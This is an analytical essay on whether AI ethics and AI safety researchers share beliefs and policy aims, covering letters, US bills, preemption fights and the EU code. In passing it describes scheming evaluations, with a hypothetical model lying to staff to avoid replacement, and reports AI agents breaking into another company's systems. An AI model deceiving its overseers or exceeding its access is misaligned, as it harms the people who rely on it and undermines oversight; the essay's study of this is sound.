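| Share of good borrowers it refuses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program looks fair by two measures, but a good borrower from group A is four times as likely to be refused. As long as the groups default at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can equalise all three measures. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter most, and it makes sense to ask the people who would suffer from them.

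### Towards a common standard

Some people who accept the mission of preventing catastrophe also want safety researchers to meet stricter standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment researchers have an unusually hard task because they need to show that something will not happen. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Researchers can't cause a catastrophe to test for one, and a model might behave well only during testing.

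Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common. With none found in ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers across the field that cite such a check extends up to about 28% (1.96² / (10 + 1.96²)).

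The pilot probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A paper can cite only earlier checks, so Navaie's method would miss later replications. Navaie also coded the papers alone and included no ethics papers, so the pilot cannot show which field checks its work better.

Navaie proposes scoring papers from 0 to 2 on how well they meet each of eight principles. Under these principles, researchers would release their code and data before publication unless the information was dangerous, report failed experiments, and claim no more than their evidence supports. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one replication from an independent team that tries to disprove the result.

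Ethics researchers could accept most of this. Navaie also treats safety as a matter of how organisations develop and use systems, and wants affected communities to be able to inspect and contest the evidence. But this gives communities a role only once a study exists, whereas Humanity AI wants them to choose the research questions.

The groups come closest to a shared standard of evidence when a failure has already occurred. Tucker and colleagues disputed the UN panel's explanation of the Hugging Face breach, but did not dispute that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Such an incident record resembles the documented cases that ethics researchers have long used, and it gives safety researchers a real failure to study, which they seldom have.

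Model evaluations have been less successful at creating agreement, especially tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Transformer quotes a paper that compares this research to attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' signs. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group of safety researchers may similarly "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". It treats the risk as serious and calls for better experiments, so leaving ethics researchers out of the community would not remove this disagreement.

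Suppose testers tell a model to keep a factory running no matter what, and let the model discover that the staff plan to replace it. The model lies to the staff in 30 of 100 runs. A safety researcher may see proof that a model can deceive people, while a sceptic may see a model doing what the testers set it up to do. Both may trust experiments in general, but Haas considered a shared faith in the scientific method too weak to define an epistemic community, because people who have it can still interpret ambiguous data differently.

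The testers could reduce the ambiguity by repeating the runs without the instruction to keep the factory open at all costs. If the model still lied in 28 of 100 runs, the instruction would explain very little of the lying. If it lied in only 2, the instruction would explain most of it, and the two groups could then argue about how often real employers give instructions like that.

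## Testing for shared policy aims

To test Haas's fourth criterion, a shared policy project, a scholar has to compare the two groups' reasons for their policy demands as well as the demands themselves. Both groups publish what they want governments to do, but they could make the same demand for different reasons. On Haas's account, members of an epistemic community recommend a policy because they have concluded from their analysis that it will work.

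### What ethics researchers have asked for

In June 2023, FAccT's executive committee published the nearest thing to a collective policy statement by ethics researchers, a single paragraph on AI harms and policy that more than 250 people signed. The signatories warned of biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and of language models that make manipulation and misinformation worse. They said research had already shown how to "design, audit, or resist AI systems" and that policymakers should make full use of it. They did not name a law, an agency or a deadline.

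The signatories are more varied than the conference's reputation might suggest. Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji signed, but so did David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who work on existential risk, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on alignment. Haydn Belfield, who three years earlier had described the whole AI community as an epistemic community, also signed. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* also highlighted Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised President Biden's White House on AI.

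Hardly anyone who works on harm from AI could object to the paragraph, so a signature shows very little about which policies a person wants, and signatures from both groups don't establish that they had a common programme. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), published two months earlier, was a little more definite. The institute, which studies the social effects of technology, wanted governments to base regulation on people's rights and to stop relying on the industry to regulate itself.

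Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) are far more specific in *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's programme for that year, which treats AI as a fight over power. They want governments to ban some uses of AI, including emotion detection, social scoring, denying health insurance claims, and setting prices or wages with surveillance data. They would make large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, and would bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. A company that trained a model on improperly obtained data would have to delete both the model and the data.

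Brennan and colleagues prefer bans to audits because bans are easier to enforce. An inspector who enforces a ban on emotion detection at work only has to find out whether an employer uses it. An auditor has to decide how accurate the software is, for which workers and by what measure, often with data from the company that sells it. They also think that audit and risk-assessment schemes have often strengthened the biggest companies. They don't expect testing to be enough, but they still want independent testing at every stage of a system's life because they don't think the industry should be "grading its own homework".

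In April 2026 the AI Now Institute published a toolkit for state and local governments that want to stop the rapid expansion of data centres. The institute's slides list options including temporary or permanent bans on new sites, limits on energy use, protection for water supplies, noise controls, fair labour requirements and an end to tax breaks (AI Now Institute, 2026).

A halt to new data centres would also slow the training of larger models, which some safety researchers want. But suppose a company promises to run a new site on additional renewable electricity, pay for its own grid connections and create permanent local jobs. That would meet many of the conditions that Brennan and colleagues set, although they would still object to how much power the company has. A safety researcher who wants to slow training would have no reason to change position, because the source of the electricity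 doesn't affect how hard a model is to control.

### What safety organisations have asked for

In September 2026, several of the best-known safety organisations set out a common minimum in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and FAR.AI, and consumer and campaign groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and reports from whistleblowers as evidence of catastrophic and plausibly existential risk.

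The signatories demanded, at a minimum, that the government rather than the companies set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that independent auditors examine models before companies deploy them, even if only internally, and that states remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. They also mentioned whistleblower protection and safety rules for children's chatbots, but did not include these in the minimum.

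That minimum does not directly limit how capable a model may become. Some safety organisations have gone further elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training in 2023, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Brennan and colleagues regard talk of artificial general intelligence largely as a myth that helps the companies, so they have little reason to ask for a law against superintelligence.

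### Sorting the demands

The table sorts the main demands from these documents and the bills and European code discussed below. Some people in each group support demands in the other group's column.

| Mostly safety | Both | Mostly ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on developing superintelligence | Binding rules in place of voluntary commitments | Bans on particular uses, such as emotion detection and social scoring |
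| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Independent testing that companies cannot refuse | Duties not to discriminate, and limits on surveillance at work |
| Government evaluators inside AI companies | Proof of safety before some systems go into use | Break-up of large technology companies |
| | Liability for harm | Deletion of models trained on improperly obtained data |
| | Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Environmental and labour conditions for data centres |
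| | Freedom for states to pass stronger laws | |

The middle column is fairly long, but the two groups may mean different things by the same demand. A law on audits has to specify whom to audit, what to look for and what happens after a bad result. Safety organisations mainly want auditors to examine the developers of the most capable models and check those models for dangerous abilities and signs of escaping control. Brennan and colleagues would also audit the employers and welfare offices that use a system, and would give councils of affected people a say in whether anyone uses it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers often use participatory methods of this kind, while safety papers almost never do.

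The demands are compatible despite these differences. One law could require both kinds of audit, and the two groups already share some technical concerns. Casper, Krueger and others argued in a FAccT paper that auditors need more than the ability to question a system, and deeper access would help an auditor looking for bias as much as one looking for deception.

More surprisingly, some ethics researchers and some safety researchers both want proof that a model is safe before it is used. Brennan and colleagues would keep foundation models out of nuclear facilities, energy grids and military systems until the models had passed the tests that engineers already use for safety-critical equipment. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, also points to those methods, though she rejects claims about extinction as unsubstantiated. Safety researchers who want approval before release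 would require it based on a model's abilities, wherever people planned to use it. Both approaches would make the company show that its model is safe, which is a much stronger requirement than publishing a report.

Whistleblower protection is a less evenly shared aim. Safety organisations care a great deal about it, partly because employees may be outsiders' only source of information about an unreleased model. AI Now's programme relies more on unions, which can reveal how an employer uses AI and also bargain over that use.

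### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines both sets of demands in one document. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks tied to a model's high-impact capabilities, including serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

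Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the main list to a secondary list, along with other risks to fundamental rights. Companies would only have to consider the risks on the secondary list.

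Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained to the Commission that the draft made duties on fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, also objected. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected people's right to reliable information.

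The change was defensible. A simple formula can discriminate as badly as an advanced model, so discrimination isn't obviously a result of high-impact capabilities, and European law already prohibits discrimination in hiring. But the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the things these models might cause, so the objectors could fairly say that the drafters were narrowing a law Parliament had passed.

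The final text, published in July 2025, is a partial compromise. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, taking fundamental rights into account, and the code gives risks to non-discrimination as an example. If a company judges such a risk to be systemic, it must assess and reduce that risk as it would the other four.

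Suppose thousands of employers use one company's model to rank job applicants. The company must always assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It must also consider whether the model could discriminate on a large scale, but it may skip a full assessment if it concludes that the problem comes from how employers use the model.

The same chapter includes much of the table's middle column. Companies must report serious incidents, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and not retaliate against staff who raise concerns about systemic risk. Both groups could welcome those procedures, but they apply automatically only to a list of risks that is much closer to safety researchers' concerns. The main exception is manipulation, which signers of the FAccT statement also warned about.

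### The fight over state AI laws

In the United States, the two groups have been on the same side of a long dispute about preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Truthout's *Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs Included in GOP's Draft Budget Bill* quotes a protest letter from a coalition that included unions, Greenpeace and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The signatories said they would undoubtedly disagree with one another about other parts of the bill, but "when it comes to this provision, we are united."

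The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to the Center for American Progress's *4 Reasons the Senate's AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025). Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes the opposition as a "horseshoe coalition" from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Later that year, the same coalition defeated an attempt to put preemption into a defence bill. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

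The dispute returned to Congress in June 2026 with a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Critics objected to it for different reasons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Ben Winters, who had signed the FAccT statement in 2023, complained in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* that the draft did nothing to protect people's data, money, jobs and communities.

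Three letters from 2026 show who was willing to sign with whom. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) asked for a federal law that protects workers from discrimination and surveillance and leaves states free to do more. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, Check My Ads' letter against the June draft, has well over 100 signatories. The third is the September letter about advanced AI.

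| Organisation | Workers' rights (Economic Policy Institute) | Against the June draft (Check My Ads) | Standards for advanced AI (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | | Signed | |
| Data & Society | Signed | Signed | |
| Future of Life Institute | Signed | | Signed |
| Encode AI | Signed | | Signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | | Signed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | | Signed | Signed |
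| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | | | Signed |
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Each of the first two letters has signatories from both communities, but none of the three was signed by both AI Now and the Future of Life Institute. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group that belongs to neither research community, is the only organisation in the table that signed all three.

The missing signatures are weak evidence of disagreement. An organisation may not have been invited to sign, or may have wanted to stay on good terms with a bill's sponsors. The Future of Life Institute joined the workers' letter only after the organisers had sent it to Congress, so it was not on the original list.

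That late signature is still interesting, because protection from discrimination and surveillance at work is mostly an ethics demand. Justen, who discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, says that AI safety has become less focused on existential risk since ChatGPT appeared and now includes worries about job losses and concentrated power. The signature fits that account, but it is weak evidence because signing a letter takes little effort.

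The letter against the June draft contains a better argument for a common interest. The draft's supporters said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, though not how they develop it. The signatories replied that companies can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training, which is part of development. A law that bans models from explaining how to make a bioweapon therefore regulates development, and so does a law that bans lending algorithms from rejecting people because of their race. Under the draft, companies could use the same legal argument against both laws. The signatories expected the threat of expensive lawsuits to discourage states even if the companies would have lost.

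The claim about training is too strong, since a company can also filter a model's answers or restrict who uses it. But the legal point is sound enough to explain why people who fear bioweapons and people who fear biased lending would both oppose the draft. They can do so without agreeing on which harm is worse or what causes either.

Opposition to preemption is also too common to reveal much about shared beliefs. In the Senate, 99 senators voted against the moratorium. A shared demand is better evidence of shared beliefs when few other people make it. If 90% of advocacy organisations opposed preemption, two organisations with nothing else in common would both oppose it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If only 10% wanted government approval before a company could release a model, two such organisations would both want it 1% of the time.

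### The federal bills of late 2026

The bills in Congress changed a lot in six months. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

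*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.
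- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Politicians' support for these bills does not show which researchers support them, but each bill's contents suggest whom it should attract. All three concern the most advanced models, so an employer that buys an ordinary program to rank job applicants would probably notice no difference. The main features that Hashim and colleagues compare come from the first two columns of the table of demands, and none would break up companies or ban emotion detection. AI Now could support the liability rule and the independent testing but still regard the whole package as a distraction from the companies' power.

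If AI Now or Data & Society endorsed the SAFE AI Act, that would be better evidence of a shared project than their signatures against preemption, because the bill is built around someone else's priorities. For the same reason, it would be good evidence if a safety organisation spent money and staff time on a ban on surveillance wages.

Even support for audits has become less distinctive. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. If the Trump administration also wants outside audits, shared support for them no longer sets the two research communities apart from everyone else.

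Safety researchers and organisations do not all want the same law either. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that many safety advocates criticised the bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic employs a large number of safety researchers, whose views may differ from those of its lobbyists. Leaving ethics researchers out gives the community a more definite programme of standards and testing for advanced AI, but its members still disagree about whether to license models, slow their development or prohibit the most powerful ones.

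### A policy project or a coalition of convenience

The alliance over state laws is best described as a coalition of convenience, since its members have little in common except an opponent. Many of them are unions and campaign groups, which Haas would have called interest groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that appear together but keep separate agendas and avoid their disagreements. That description fits most of the joint letters.

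Independent testing and binding rules are a more plausible policy project. Both groups believe that competition leads companies to neglect testing, that opacity hides faults, and that weak governance lets harm continue. If those beliefs are right, outside testers with legal powers are a sensible remedy, so the policy follows from shared causal beliefs, as Haas requires. But the project covers only the oversight of AI companies, not what governments should do if the tests show that nobody can control the most capable models.

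Three kinds of evidence would help show whether the two groups share even this narrow project. One is how they respond to a bill that makes them choose between their own aims and the other group's. Suppose Congress offered strict testing of advanced models in return for overriding state laws against biased hiring software. The safety organisations that signed the September letter said that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards, but this bill would offer them stronger standards on the subject they care about most. If they refused it because of the hiring laws, they would be giving up those standards for the other group's aims. Ethics organisations would face the same test if Congress offered strong rules on hiring in return for exempting the developers of advanced models.

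Detailed text that researchers from both groups have written together is also evidence of shared policy aims. A joint proposal that specified which companies to audit, for which harms, with what access and with what penalties would be stronger evidence than any number of letters, because the researchers would have had to agree on questions that a letter can leave out.

The third test is how the groups respond when a policy fails. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to change their position if evidence undermined the beliefs behind it. Suppose auditors examined 40 advanced models over three years and serious incidents remained as common as before. If both groups concluded that audits don't restrain companies under competitive pressure, and revised their demands, they would be reasoning from a shared belief. If safety organisations began demanding limits on training while ethics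 organisations kept defending audits as a way to embarrass the companies, they had probably wanted audits for different reasons.

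## Weighing each side's claims that the other lacks standing

Some people in both groups would skip these tests because they think the other group shouldn't advise anyone on AI risk. Their complaints usually mix claims about evidence, for example that a danger is speculative, with claims about who pays the other group, what its members believe or what they stand to gain.

Anyone choosing experts can mostly ignore claims about the researchers themselves if outsiders can check the work. If a researcher paid by a billionaire publishes an experiment with its code, anyone can rerun it. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word. If a company announces that its new model tried to escape during a test but keeps the records private, outsiders can fairly ask what the company gains from the announcement.

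### What ethics researchers have said about AI safety

In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Timnit Gebru called effective altruism an "overwhelmingly white male group" and named the billionaires who paid for its work on AI, including Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it from such donors, and a safety workshop at a leading conference was offering $100,000 in best-paper prizes. Gebru concluded that research priorities follow the funding.

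Funding may well explain why a subject is popular, but a well-funded result can still be correct. The point about the movement's membership is more useful to someone appointing a panel, since people with similar lives may overlook the same harms. It is a reason to add members to the panel rather than exclude existing ones.

Gebru also claims in her essay that people who feared a dangerous AI started a race to build one. OpenAI, whose founders wanted to make AGI beneficial, released GPT-3 in 2020, and other companies hurried to build larger models. Meta took down the public demo of one of them, Galactica, after three days because researchers had got it to praise suicide and eating crushed glass. If Gebru is right, safety researchers badly misjudged the effects of their own strategy, which bears on their expertise. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is closer to the safety side, concedes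 in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the heads of the three leading laboratories pay at least lip service to safety while racing ahead. It is harder to say how much of the race they caused, because Meta had commercial reasons to build language models whatever OpenAI did.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, quickly distanced themselves from the letter. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the recommendations, such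 as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, argues that the harm comes from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

This is a substantive disagreement about causes and remedies. Mitchell's objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* is also substantive. She said nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A regulator would need to know whether that meant more computing power, higher test scores or something else.

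Mitchell also said that the letter promoted a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters. The largest was the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some people suspected Musk wanted a pause so that his planned laboratory could catch up. Even if he did, his motive is little evidence of why thousands of other people signed. Mitchell worked for an AI company too, Hugging Face, but that is no reason to discount the point about GPT-4, because anyone can check whether the letter defines the term.

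In May 2023, hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI (Goudarzi 2023). In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender replied that the real threats were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of their wages. Those harms are real, but they are not evidence against a risk of extinction.

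*The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, as saying there was no evidence that AI "is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". That was a fair challenge in 2023, at least on whether malevolent superintelligence was imminent. The Hugging Face breach has since made it harder to say there is no evidence of AI systems escaping control, though it required neither malevolence nor superintelligence. Dismissing extinction risk doesn't make someone an ethics researcher. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted companies to build AI as fast as possible, also called people who worried about it unscientific.

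Gebru and Torres made the most sweeping attack in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of overlapping movements with high hopes for technology: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explain that they needed a short name because figures such as Nick Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements. They argue that the pursuit of AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and still carries racist and ableist attitudes, and that its supporters use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

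An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and ethics researchers still use correlations to measure bias. Gebru and Torres would have a stronger case against a particular safety researcher if they could show that eugenic ideas had changed that person's results.

The paper's engineering argument is much better. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the problem as a supposedly safe system whose uses are "undefined". Engineers can test a bridge because they know roughly what traffic it will carry, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. A safety researcher could accept this argument without accepting the paper's claims about eugenics.

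Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting off the second half of a statement by Hinton. Hinton had said that machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a worse threat than bias and discrimination, but added that the latter "need to be confronted urgently". The accusation is serious whatever anyone thinks of Gebru and Torres's politics, and readers can check it against the original interview.

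### What safety researchers have said about AI ethics

Häggström expected to find safety researchers telling ethics researchers to be quiet as often as the reverse. He found little beyond a snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's, and concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers.

This fits the texts above, but Häggström relied on his own reading and conversations. People can also exclude others without complaining about them. For example, a funder that filters out every proposal unrelated to catastrophe, as Project Tailwind does, doesn't need to argue against ethics research.

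Safety researchers who exclude ethics work tend to call it non-technical or off topic. "Non-technical" is a poor reason, because plenty of AI safety research isn't technical either. "Off topic" can be a good reason if the topic is specific. Even a good study of wage theft has little to offer a panel on whether models can copy themselves to other computers, though it would be on topic for a panel on AI and employment.

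Some of the dismissals are purely political. When someone posted Gebru's Wired essay on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter wrote of "bad-faith hit-pieces that deploy the language of wokeism". Another commenter thought Gebru was wrong about the movement but right to worry about exploited data workers and concentrated power, and suggested that the best reply would be to work on those problems.

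Häggström also speculates about why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk. Some may have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they came to believe the subject was silly. Others may see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, which makes it hard to think about a disaster that kills everyone. Arguments about far-future generations may have put others off. He thinks the dismissal needs explaining because, he says, ethics researchers rarely offer good counterarguments. His main example is his own debate with Virginia Dignum.

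Häggström admits that this is the most speculative part of the essay, and like the eugenics argument, it explains away people's views instead of answering them. But he is right that an ethics researcher who tells a government to ignore loss of control should give it an argument. Contributory expertise in discrimination doesn't extend to loss of control. A safety researcher who calls discrimination a minor problem should give an argument too.

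Others have tried to settle the matter by introducing new terms, such as "AI existential safety". Yudkowsky and others also used "AI notkilleveryoneism", which companies were unlikely to adopt because it was so clumsy.

This is a fairly harmless kind of boundary-work. The word separates one subject from others without implying that people who study the others are incompetent. It would become exclusionary if its users also insisted that every grant and panel seat labelled "AI safety" belonged to them.

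A missing signature on one of the 2023 letters doesn't reliably show which side someone is on, though people sometimes use the letters that way. The person may have disagreed, been too busy or not heard about the letter in time. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", publicly disagreed. Krueger signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement on present harms, which appeared within weeks of each other.

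### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most common objection to AI safety in 2023 was that it distracts people from harm that is already happening. An editorial in *Nature* that June told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply, points out that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That answers the charge that the risk is speculative, but attention to a real risk can still distract people from other problems.

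Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the argument out in steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves.
3. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their bills on future AI.

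The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked of each effect whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the dangers. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

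They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning its training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check each step for themselves. The weakest step is probably the one about politicians, because the evidence dates from 2024. Since then, the drafters of the European code have moved discrimination to a secondary list, and the three main federal bills in the United States have all concerned the most advanced models. These developments look more like the fourth effect, but they still don't show that talk of extinction displaced anything, since Congress might have ignored biased hiring software anyway.

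*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on the public, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines on one topic, which was existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, each outcome's likelihood and impact.

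The headlines about existential risk worked as expected. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
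| Impact, second experiment | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Likelihood, second experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Capability, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| Impact, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |

Only the first of these changes, a rise, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, just missed significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment repeated the question with more people and did not replicate the fall. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that experiment, worked back from the published *p*-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42.

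This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but it doesn't show what months of coverage would do. Participants can also rate two dangers as equally serious, while editors have limited space on the front page, and the experiments did not observe editors, funders or lawmakers. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

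Häggström describes two other studies, both from 2023. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose that year after the two letters appeared. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may not have caused the rise. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on AI ethics.

Whether one group's gain is the other's loss depends partly on whether the total money or attention is fixed. Suppose a Senate committee plans ten hearings on AI, eight of them about present harms. If fear of extinction persuades it to hold 20 hearings and spend 12 on catastrophe, present harms still get eight. If it keeps to ten and spends six on catastrophe, they get four. Research money is often less of a problem, because a foundation devoted to catastrophic risk would probably not have paid for a study of wage theft.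 Lawmakers' time is harder to expand. A British House of Lords committee apparently worried about this, since *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports its view that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Even if one group's warnings do draw attention away from another's, that doesn't make either group less expert. A seismologist whose warning displaces news coverage of a flood still knows about earthquakes. An official could address the distraction by giving each subject its own hearing time.

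### Whether warnings about AI serve the companies

A related charge is that companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) describes three versions. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, because software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that they draw attention away from present harms. The third, and most popular, is that companies use them to persuade governments to let only a few large companies build AI, which critics call regulatory capture.

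Alexander replies that plenty of people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The executives' fears are also older than their companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

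This is strong evidence against a plot, at least as the reason the field exists. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's further claim that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, because the survey results he cites don't compare the two groups.

The best answer to Alexander is to accept that the executives are sincere and point out that their warnings can still help them. An opinion piece in Flux suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with the harm its products already do. In an interview that the Chinese website Eastmoney republished in October 2026, Gebru argued that companies must not use a model's "loss of control" as an excuse to avoid liability. Another critic made the same point in a Wired interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), saying that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it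 decided to fall.

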